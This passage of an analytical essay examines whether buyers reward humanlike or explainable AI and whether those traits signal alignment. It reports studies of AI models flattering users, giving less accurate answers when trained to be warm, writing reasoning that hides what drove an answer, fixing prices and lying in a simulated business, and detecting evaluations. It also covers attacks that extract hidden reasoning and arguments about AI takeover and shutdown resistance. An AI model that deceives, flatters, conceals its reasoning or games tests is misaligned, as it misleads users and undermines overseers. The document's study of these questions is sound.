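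The bank gave in that August. It admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and let the staff stay, move to other jobs or leave (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). If the union was right, the bank had misjudged how many calls would still need a human, and it kept people to handle those calls rather than paying extra for the human touch.

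The bank has kept using AI since. In February 2026, Commonwealth Bank announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to help staff build new skills and find other roles. Later that year it was preparing to extend an AI agent, which directs customers to the right kind of support, to more of its businesses, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. It also cut more technology staff. In November the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced questions in parliament about thousands of jobs lost to AI and offshoring, as The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports.

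### Charging customers for a human

The most direct market test of a human premium would be a firm that offers the same service from an AI or a human and charges a different price for each. Customers would have to wait equally long for either, and both would need the same power to fix the customer's problem.

Klarna comes close to describing human service as a premium product. Its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wants to make human assistance a "VIP experience" while AI answers the easy questions, and the company has started recruiting some of its agents from among its customers (CX Dive). But CX Dive mentions no separate charge, and without a price we can't tell how much customers would pay for a human. If human agents also handle the difficult cases, customers may want one because their problem is difficult.

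Software companies have long sold premium support plans, but these usually combine a named contact with faster replies and more expert staff. A business that buys one may care only about the faster replies.

A firm that charged separately for human service would need a fairly high price. In Tannenbaum's trial of a sales agent, a conversation cost $3.40 with a human and 6 cents with the AI, so the firm would have to bring in $3.34 more per human conversation to cover the difference. Customers may not value a human that much. In the Chinese parcel study, a price cut of about 14 cents was enough to move roughly a quarter of one station's parcels from robots to human couriers. Someone chasing a $200 refund might well pay $3.34 for a person who can sort it out, but would probably be furious at having to pay the company to correct its own mistake. That may be one reason firms rarely charge for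 human service.

### Why firms pay more for some AI models

Firms that buy AI models pay a large premium, though it is hard to say what for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined business use of language models through OpenRouter, a marketplace with hundreds of models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They compared closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its chosen partners, with open ones, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Many companies host the same open models and compete on price.

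At the same level of measured intelligence, open models were about 90% cheaper. Yet they accounted for less than 30% of tokens, the small chunks of text by which vendors charge. Suppose that a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an equally intelligent open one costs $1. A buyer who knows about both and still picks the closed model must think that

the value of everything the intelligence score leaves out ≥ $10 − $1 = $9.

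At those prices, with 30% of the tokens, open models would collect only about 4% of the money.

Benchmarks test only some abilities, so a closed model may be better at the buyer's own work than its score suggests. The buyer may also trust its vendor more with confidential data, or want a support contract in case the system breaks down. A large company may already have an agreement with the cloud provider that sells the closed model, and may not think another supplier is worth the legal and security review. Some buyers care where the developer is based, and others stay with what they know. In the Azure data, most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that open and closed models differ in ways the scores miss, but their data don't show which of these differences buyers are paying for.

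Humanlikeness is unlikely to be the reason firms pay for closed models. Open models also learn from human writing and can chat like a person, so a firm doesn't need a closed model to get a humanlike one. Buyers favour models near the frontier for programming, where the output goes into software and customers may never talk to the model. Users mostly choose much less intelligent models for role-play, where seeming like a person presumably matters most.

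Buyers sometimes pay more for reasons unrelated to the model. When several companies host the same open model, a host that cuts its price by 10% increases its sales by only slightly more than 10%, at least in the short run. If price were all that mattered, nearly everyone would move to the cheapest host. The model is the same at every host, so buyers who stay with a more expensive one can't be paying for a more humanlike or better aligned model. They must be staying for speed or reliability, or out of habit.

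Alignment is harder to rule out, because it overlaps with trust. When Anthropic releases a new Sonnet model, customers switch to it mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly at all from other companies' models. This could be loyalty to a safer product, since Anthropic advertises its safety work, or it could be that customers had built their software around Sonnet or found it good at programming. A firm may also trust a vendor to protect its data and provide support without knowing what the model would do when nobody is checking.

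## Will buyers pay to understand how an AI decides?

An insurer might want its claims AI to explain its decisions so that staff can catch mistakes. The insurer might need reasons to give a regulator or a policyholder who sues. Or it might just find that explanations make callers and managers feel better about the system.

Buyers' reasons for wanting explanations matter because a false explanation can reassure people just as well as a true one. Staff who rely on a false explanation will miss mistakes, and an insurer that gives a court a false reason may be penalized, at least if somebody checks. Premise 4, that buyers pay to understand how an AI decides, therefore gives developers a reason to supply true explanations only if buyers want them for better decisions or for accountability.

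### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people want explanations when real loans depend on their decisions. Chan planned for about 2,500 online participants in the main experiment, according to the design's public registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and considered two unemployed borrowers who each wanted $10,000. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both.

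Many of them could also choose whether to see why the AI had rated the borrowers this way. The detailed explanations used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose an AI puts the risk of default at 10% for a typical applicant, 20% for one with a gap in employment, 14% for one with a low income and 30% for one with both. The gap adds 10 points when income is normal and 16 when it is low, so SHAP assigns it the average, 13 points. Low income adds 4 points without a gap and 10 with one, so it gets 7. Together they account for the 20-point difference between the applicant with both and a typical one. Some of Chan's explanations listed race and gender among the facts behind the AI's prediction.

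Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants looked at the AI's prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they had the choice. Some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others got $1 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the later paper, reports that those paid by repayment were more likely to seek the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was clearest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost vanished when Chan replaced these with arbitrary details (odd and even phone numbers, in the registered plan).

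Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, interprets this as willful ignorance. Participants who learn that the AI rated a borrower riskier for being a woman must either risk their bonus or knowingly profit from discrimination. If they don't look at the explanation, they can take the money with a clearer conscience. Explanations did change decisions, making participants who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

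Chan also let people cut the bonuses of others who had followed a biased recommendation. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of participants whose pay depended on loan repayment, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. A loan officer who expects an audit may have more reason to check for bias. Without an audit, a claims manager whose bonus depends on low payouts might prefer an AI that doesn't explain its decisions. But the participants weren't professional loan officers and had at most a dollar at stake, so the size of the effect in a real bank could be quite different.

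### When an explanation is worth most

People also pass up explanations for reasons other than fairness. In a second experiment, Chan took fairness out of the decision and asked participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labeled the loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants could bid for an explanation to learn whether that was the reason, under the same random-price rule as in the game market.

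They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had marked the borrower down because of the gap, participants could ignore its warning, since they now had information it lacked. If the low rating had another cause, they should still take the warning seriously.

Suppose that a correct guess earns $1 and that the gap is the AI's reason half the time. Default is 70% likely if the AI has another reason, but only 30% likely if its reason is the harmless gap. Somebody who knows about the certificate but not the AI's reason will be right half the time. With the explanation, they can guess "default" in one case and "repaid" in the other and be right 70% of the time. The explanation is worth

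$1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 20 cents.

Before they knew about the certificate, they would probably have assumed that the borrower had lost a job and guessed "default" either way, and an explanation has no value if it can't change the guess.

Participants lowered their bids when they should have raised them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the average valuation fell by 25.6% after participants received the private information, and rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. They may have felt that they already knew enough, though their information was useful only with the explanation.

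An experienced claims clerk may know that a caller's three earlier claims all came from one faulty boiler. That clerk would benefit from learning that the AI had flagged the caller for frequent claims. A vendor may have to teach buyers what such explanations are for before it can charge for them.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Buyers have little reason to pay for explanations that don't help, and the evidence that explanations help is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help in finding brief arousals in recordings of people's sleep. On a score that counts both missed events and false alarms, users did about 18% better with a transparent AI than with an opaque one, and about 30% better when they used the AI for quality control. They also found the transparent version more useful and easier to check. However, its advantage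 in counting the total arousals per recording wasn't statistically significant.

In a field experiment, giving people written reasons for an AI's recommendations made them more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve their decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 entries for an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some got recommendations from an AI, and some got the same recommendations with written reasons.

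The AI's reasons may have made some decisions worse. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a later version of the paper, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. People who read the reasons were especially likely to reject ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The AI was GPT-4, which is now old. A newer model would presumably give better advice but also write more persuasive reasons.

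The difference may be because a sleep specialist can check the AI's reasons against the recording, whereas nobody can yet check whether a new idea will succeed. But people don't always check even when they can. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations of suggested changes to a rota, but accepted as many suggestions as before and felt no more confident. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the rota.

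It is easier to reassure buyers than to help them understand how an AI decides. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) discusses "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information but persuade people by looking informative. A vendor could sell these to customers who want only to feel comfortable.

### What consumers would give up

In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in features and cost. Researchers use this kind of survey, called a conjoint analysis, to infer the value of each feature from what people give up to get it. People valued an assistant that explained itself, but minor costs were enough to outweigh that value. In an earlier draft (2021), they concluded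 that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation would have to.

The survey predates ChatGPT, so its respondents had to imagine assistants far more capable than the ones they knew. In a similar survey of 833 Japanese adults, published in 2024, transparency ranked first, ahead of performance, according to Asia Research News' *AI assistants offer challenging choice*. But the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, said that cost remained a strong factor and that transparency was a secondary concern for many consumers. Such rankings depend on the options in the survey, because price matters less when all the assistants cost about the same. Neither survey required respondents to pay for an assistant.

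Consumers do put a substantial price on some invisible features. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reading their conversations. This was also a choice experiment, so the estimate may be too high. But users can easily see the harm in a stranger reading their messages, while an unexplained answer to a question about dinner does them almost none.

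Companies don't seem to have found a good way to charge consumers for explanations. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* notes that explanations aimed at consumers remain rare, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to make money from them, and proposes selling advertising alongside them. Someone refused a loan because of low income might then see an advertisement for evening classes, or for a loan on much worse terms.

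### Where regulators demand reasons

Banks have a stronger motive, because regulators can stop them from using a model they can't explain. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including bank managers, developers and consultants. Most worked for European institutions. The researchers asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explain their order. They used the rankings to start a conversation, not to calculate averages.

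Systems had to meet requirements for accuracy and compliance before anything else counted. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability, "you would just not get the approval". Some people ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding came next, since staff won't use a tool they can't follow or defend. Speed and cost mattered mainly as limits on what was practical.

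The interviews suggest that much of the demand for explanations comes from regulators. Two participants said European banking authorities don't allow opaque models, such as neural networks, to make decisions. In Asia, another participant's bank had used an opaque model to preapprove customers for credit cards based on unconventional data, such as how often they logged into its app. The model helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. Someone else familiar with the region's lighter rules said of questions about how models work, "I don't really get the questions".

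If these accounts are typical, banks pay for explanations when they have to, but use an opaque model when it makes more money and nobody asks for an explanation. One participant reported being willing to give up some accuracy for a model that was easier to explain, but the study's evidence for such trade-offs is limited.

An explanation that satisfies a regulator may not help staff understand the AI. One developer's colleagues couldn't follow a SHAP chart because they were used to simpler statistics, so the developer had to translate it into descriptions they recognised. Others now use language models for this, though one participant warned that the fluent result may have little to do with what the original AI based its decision on.

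Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology in which employees had to defend AI decisions they often didn't fully understand. They rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. Having to defend these decisions gives employees a good reason to want true explanations, but they don't usually sign the contract with the vendor.

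Rules can't guarantee good explanations either. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), 194 participants in a graduate course wrote explanations for users of an imaginary device that screens for eye disease. The researchers varied the policy's wording and how strictly they enforced it, and found that developers struggle to write explanations that users find meaningful.

### How a mandate can backfire

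Requiring every firm to explain its AI fully looks like an obvious remedy if buyers ask for too little. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, built a model in which this can leave both firms and customers worse off. It has two competing firms, for example two lenders that use AI to decide on loans. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from choosing a lender is

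θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|.

Here q is the quality of the lender's service, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from a poor explanation. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. The distance |x − e| is how badly the lender's way of explaining suits this customer, and t is how much a bad fit bothers people.

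Two lenders can explain the same refusal differently. One might tell applicants what counted against them, and the other what they would have to change to get the loan. When explanations are partial, each kind suits some customers better, so each lender can charge those customers more. Full explanations suit everybody, so the lenders lose this advantage and have to compete on price.

Suppose that the lenders explain in opposite ways, offer equal quality and t is $10. In a standard model of this kind, each lender charges t(1 − ξ) above the cost of serving a customer, which is $10 with no explanations, $5 when explanations are half complete and nothing when they are full. But the lenders have also spent money on the quality of their service, so with full explanations they would lose money and leave the market, and customers could not get these loans.

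When explanations are optional, a firm can use them to stand out. The better firm does this when customers care mainly about explanations, the two firms explain in different ways, and the regulator recommends a high enough level of explanation. It offers explanations, improves its quality and raises its price, while the other firm offers none and competes by charging less. When customers care mainly about quality, both firms offer explanations, but doing so doesn't change their profits.

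Without a regulator, two firms that explain their AI's decisions in different ways may both stop at the same level, short of a full explanation, even though explaining costs nothing in the model. Each leaves a little unexplained because that protects its price.

In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, requiring explanations usually makes society better off than leaving them optional, or at least no worse off, provided that the regulator chooses the right level of detail. The danger comes from always requiring full explanations.

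The model assumes that customers value explanations, so it can't show whether premise 4 is true. It also has no term for whether an explanation is accurate. It leaves out the risk that a rival could use explanations to copy a firm's AI, because the researchers knew of no such case in 2022. Copying is now the main reason AI companies give for hiding their models' reasoning.

### Readable reasoning as a product

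Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A buyer who can read this text may be able to see where the model went wrong, or stop an agent before it does something destructive. The text may not match what really produced the answer, but companies already treat it as valuable.

Anthropic shows its customers either a summary of a model's reasoning or nothing. For models from 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* promised "varying levels of transparency" into their step-by-step thinking. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, customers never see the raw reasoning, many models leave out even the summary by default, and the price is the same either way. With Claude Fable 5, customers must ask for the summary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Since the summary costs nothing extra, its use can't show how much customers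 would pay for it.

The companies say they are concerned about distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their protected reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also encrypts the reasoning it sends to customers, so their software can return it to the model during a long task without anybody reading it.

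Summaries of a model's reasoning are less useful for copying the model than the exact text. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and security work. Those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI has also made the exact text much harder to extract. One kind of attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

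O'Shei, who writes about software, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to trace what their agents did. He concedes that the text isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. An insurer trying to find out why its AI refused a claim would have only a summary written by the vendor's system, or perhaps no reasoning at all if nobody had changed the default.

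A company will presumably show the full text of its model's reasoning only if customers would pay more for it than the company expects to lose from copying. So far, customers don't seem willing to pay that much. Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can read everything it writes, yet the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied mostly paid far more for closed models. Whatever else influenced them, evidently few cared enough about reading the reasoning to switch to open models.

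Buyers may soon have less of an AI's reasoning to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. If some of that reasoning never becomes text, OpenAI couldn't sell customers a complete written record of it.

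## Does humanlike or legible mean aligned?

Premise 5 says that the humanlikeness and legibility that buyers reward go with alignment. Four invented systems show how these qualities can come apart.

An AI worker can be both humanlike and misaligned. For example, a claims assistant might have a warm manner and tell callers what they want to hear. A homeowner asks whether her policy covers a pipe that has leaked for months. The assistant detects that she is upset and tells her she has a strong case, so she puts off the repair to wait for money that never comes.

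An alien optimizer can do exactly what its users intend. For example, a route planner might send delivery vans on loops that no dispatcher would draw and nobody can explain. The vans still arrive on time, the drivers get their breaks, and the routes are just as good in weeks when nobody audits them.

An AI pensions adviser whose owner has told it to put customers first talks like an experienced colleague. It admits what it doesn't know and steers customers away from products that would earn the owner a commission, so it is both humanlike and aligned. An opaque system that schedules repairs for a landlord is neither legible nor aligned. The landlord scores it on how many jobs it closes, and it closes a job whenever a tenant misses a call, even if the tenant still has no hot water.

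Premise 5 can survive these cases, because it needs only a tendency. A feature is evidence of alignment if aligned systems have it more often than misaligned ones:

odds that a system with the feature is aligned = odds for systems in general × (share of aligned systems with the feature ÷ share of misaligned systems with it).

Suppose half the claims AIs on sale to an insurer are aligned, so the odds that any one of them is aligned are 1 to 1. If 90% of the aligned AIs and 90% of the others are friendly, the odds for a friendly system are still 1 to 1. If 90% of the aligned AIs give true reasons for their decisions but only 30% of the others do, the odds for a system that gives true reasons rise to 3 to 1. Premise 5 holds only if the features that buyers reward are more common among aligned AIs than among others, and remain so after vendors learn what buyers reward.

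### Characters learned from people

One reason to expect humanlike AI to be more aligned is that people can usually predict and correct minds like their own. A manager who has supervised clerks knows how they cut corners, and would know where to look if an AI clerk did the same. The mistakes of an alien optimizer, such as a route planner, could turn up anywhere. Another reason is that AI models learn largely from human writing, so they may pick up human restraint along with human language.

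Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest recent version of this second argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which sells the kind of assistant they describe. A language model first learns to predict how vast numbers of texts continue. To do this well, it has to model the people in them, including what they want and how they will react. Further training then refines one character, the helpful assistant. Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers, *persona selection model*, that "you're talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

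The theory would explain why models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for started to express a desire to harm people, while models trained to write it on request didn't. Marks and colleagues argue that training moves a model toward the kind of character who would behave the way it is trained to. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious, but someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controls much of this bad behaviour and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

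If the theory is right, training an assistant to be dishonest in small ways could make it more dishonest in general. Marks and colleagues predict that an assistant which learns to deny knowing its confidential instructions, rather than declining to reveal them, will become more willing to lie. Training a sales bot to deny being an AI might have the same effect, and the bot could then also lie to the buyer who wanted that feature.

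A humanlike character can still be a bad one. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with orders to maximize profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as some human executives do. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". These traits should be easier to recognise than alien drives, which helps anyone checking a system for danger, but the theory doesn't imply that they are rare.

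It is also unclear whether the character explains everything an assistant does. Some people picture the underlying model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. Others picture a neutral machine that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a company trains a model to keep users engaged and the model learns to switch to whichever character keeps each user talking. The system as a whole would then be trying to hold users' attention, even though every character seemed human and none had that aim.

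In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a person flips a coin. The person would ask for a simple dice calculation if it landed heads, or for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version from before assistant training was typically close to even. So the assistant's preferences had affected text that a human was supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which picture is right. They also accept that their theory may become less accurate as companies do more of the later training, particularly for work unlike anything humans do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

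### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

If humanlike characters can be dangerous, can alien ones be safe? Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say no in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith broke their argument into steps:

- Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
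- What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
- A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and reshape it to suit itself.
- So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will do this.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but isn't sure of it, partly because models learn human concepts so early in training. He objects to the argument's move from strange drives to catastrophe. In the essay behind the talk, he grants that an AI that pursued a long-term goal as hard as possible would need almost perfect values, because extreme effort magnifies small errors. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, and he wouldn't trust a human with unlimited power either.

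He thinks safe instruction-following mainly requires an AI to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever those actions might achieve. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also agree in situations where lying would gain it power. Similarly, an image classifier can label a doctored photograph of a gorilla as a school bus, which no human would do, but classifiers work well enough on most ordinary pictures, including ones unlike those they trained on.

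In the essay, Carlsmith uses "human-like" in an unusual sense, to mean motives built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them, so an AI devoted to making paperclips would count. Actual human motives could be a problem. As he says in the talk, humans don't let other people shut them down and don't much like brainwashing, but a safe AI may have to accept both shutdown and retraining, which a humanlike character might resent. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about an assistant that believes its developer has mistreated it.

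Carlsmith also concedes to the pessimists that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power. An AI with a long-term goal may also find ways to cause harm without violating its scruples. If it refuses to lie, for example, it may look for a harmful plan that involves no lying. This problem would arise even if its scruples were thoroughly human.

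One member of Carlsmith's audience said that if AI improves very fast, the situations developers test will differ hugely from the ones that matter. Carlsmith agreed that this would be scarier, and said developers should avoid increasing an AI's abilities and freedom at the same time. Another audience member pointed out that image classifiers don't search for options, whereas a powerful AI might search until it found the strange cases where honesty and schmonesty differ. Carlsmith answered that an honest person uses honesty to rule out actions and doesn't hunt for the most honest one possible, so the concept may be tested less severely. He accepted that an AI with long-term goals would still search for ways around its rules.

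The hardest objection was about timing. A questioner described a company that has just invented a new kind of AI, has two months before a rival catches up, and wants to put a million copies in charge of its research. Carlsmith replied that safety methods developed for the old kind might not work on the new one. His case is strongest for systems built much like today's but somewhat more capable.

The hypothetical route planner is safe partly because it can only propose routes, whatever its motives. Carlsmith counts limits on what an AI can do as part of safety. A claims AI that can read emails, move money and instruct other software can go wrong in many more ways, so its buyer has more reason to care whether it would refuse to misuse these abilities.

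### What warmth does to accuracy

Buyers notice an AI worker's warm manner at once, but they don't see its scruples directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when developers train models to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

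The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. For example, most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

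The extra training could have damaged the models regardless of its style, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and concise. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

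A careful buyer could easily miss the problem. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on one test, and they refused harmful requests just as often. The errors appeared in answers to open-ended questions and were worse when users were sad, as people calling an insurer about a flooded kitchen often are.

Suppose, with invented prices, that each wrong answer eventually costs the insurer $20 and that a warm manner brings in an extra $1 of business per question. At 7.4 extra errors per 100 questions, warmth costs about $1.48 per question, so the insurer should do without it. But if the insurer traces only one error in ten back to the AI, warmth will seem to cost about 15 cents, and the insurer will buy the less accurate system. Errors that harm callers but never reach the insurer's accounts add to the cost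 it overlooks.

The models in the experiment are now old, and developers may have found better ways to make an assistant friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method would have this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Developers could therefore build the pensions adviser in the third invented case, but they would have to do so deliberately.

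### Flattery and the people who like it

Flattery does harm even without a warm manner. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

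They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or criticised them. Those who got the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many participants called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair".

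In another of the experiments, flattery swayed people equally whether the AI's replies were warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. When people were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than advice they believed was human, but it influenced them just as much. Flattery from a machine-like bot can therefore do as much harm as flattery from a humanlike one, and buyers don't protect themselves from it by avoiding humanlike features.

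The preference for flattery may be weaker than it looks, because participants had no neutral AI to compare it with. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical AI had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked the scolding more than they enjoyed the praise. Participants also only said that they would come back, and were not asked to pay. But the result fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations in which the assistant flattered them.

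OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It updated the model in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as evidence that the trade-off they measured already affects products people use.

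Many users were nonetheless fond of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers. They weren't asking for the withdrawn update, and some may just have preferred the way GPT-4o wrote. A subscription also included much else, so the episode doesn't show how much they would pay to keep GPT-4o. But it shows that customers can push a developer to keep a model for reasons other than its accuracy.

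Cheng and colleagues finished testing in August 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5, so these figures can't show whether newer models flatter less. Flattery also depends on how people write. The UK's AI Security Institute found that one of several factors is how sure users say they are. An insurer that tests a claims AI with calm, neutral questions may therefore see less flattery than its callers will.

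Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will stop AI from flattering users, since users like the flattery even though it harms them. This is most plausible for consumer products, where the person who enjoys the flattery also chooses the product. Employers have more reason to object when an AI tells staff that their bad plans are good, but they may not find out.

### Does a model's reasoning show what drove its answer?

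The argument for premise 5 from legibility avoids these problems if buyers can read an AI's reasons and those are its real reasons. But a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

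Those models are nearly two years old, but a newer one can still write reasoning that doesn't determine its answer. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct. It then began its answer with "No", called the equation incorrect, and corrected itself in the next sentence. The researchers attribute this to a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. The model's reasoning doesn't mention such a habit.

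Anyone can check that sum, but bias across many decisions is harder to detect. If a claims AI tended to reject claims from callers in certain postcodes, its reasoning might cite the policy wording every time, and the insurer would need to compare thousands of decisions to notice. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning, as Anthropic's do, have even less direct evidence of what produced the decision.

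Written reasoning is still useful. A model that plans a fraud in plain words reveals the plan to anyone who reads its reasoning, and some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. But this depends on the writing staying readable. Marks and colleagues think it would if models treat the reasoning as the assistant character's thoughts. Training could turn it into a shorthand that no human can follow if models treat it only as working space. They don't know which way models treat it.

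Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its own account of itself. Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks its internal activity for signs of traits such as deception. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model represents its own deceit in much the same way as deceit in a novel, researchers can use examples of lying in human writing to learn what to look for. But they could miss anything alien that the model learned later, because, as Marks and colleagues admit, the patterns researchers can interpret may be mostly those left over from its early training on human text.

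### What a buyer would have to check

A friendly voice has no clear connection with alignment, and training for warmth can make an assistant less reliable. Behavioural humanlikeness is more useful because it helps people predict where a system will fail, but a predictable system may still do harm, for example by fixing prices. In motivational humanlikeness, restraint matters most, meaning that the AI refuses to cheat or deceive even when it would gain by it. It doesn't need human ambitions or a human fear of death, and if Carlsmith is right, its reasons for refusing can be somewhat alien.

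Legibility matters for alignment only if it lets people predict when that restraint will fail. A readable explanation helps only if it reports what actually drove the decision. Otherwise, people have to rely on interpretability and on tests of what the system does when it has something to gain.

An insurer could run such a test by giving its AI clerk a batch of invented claims in which the easiest way to improve its score is to mislead the caller, and making it look as though nobody is checking. Suppose that 95% of aligned clerks would pass but only 19% of misaligned ones. If the odds that the clerk is aligned were even beforehand, a pass would raise them to 5 to 1, which a charming manner could not do. The test loses its value if the clerk can detect that the claims are invented, so Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they have detected a test.

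## Does competition reward developers for aligned systems?

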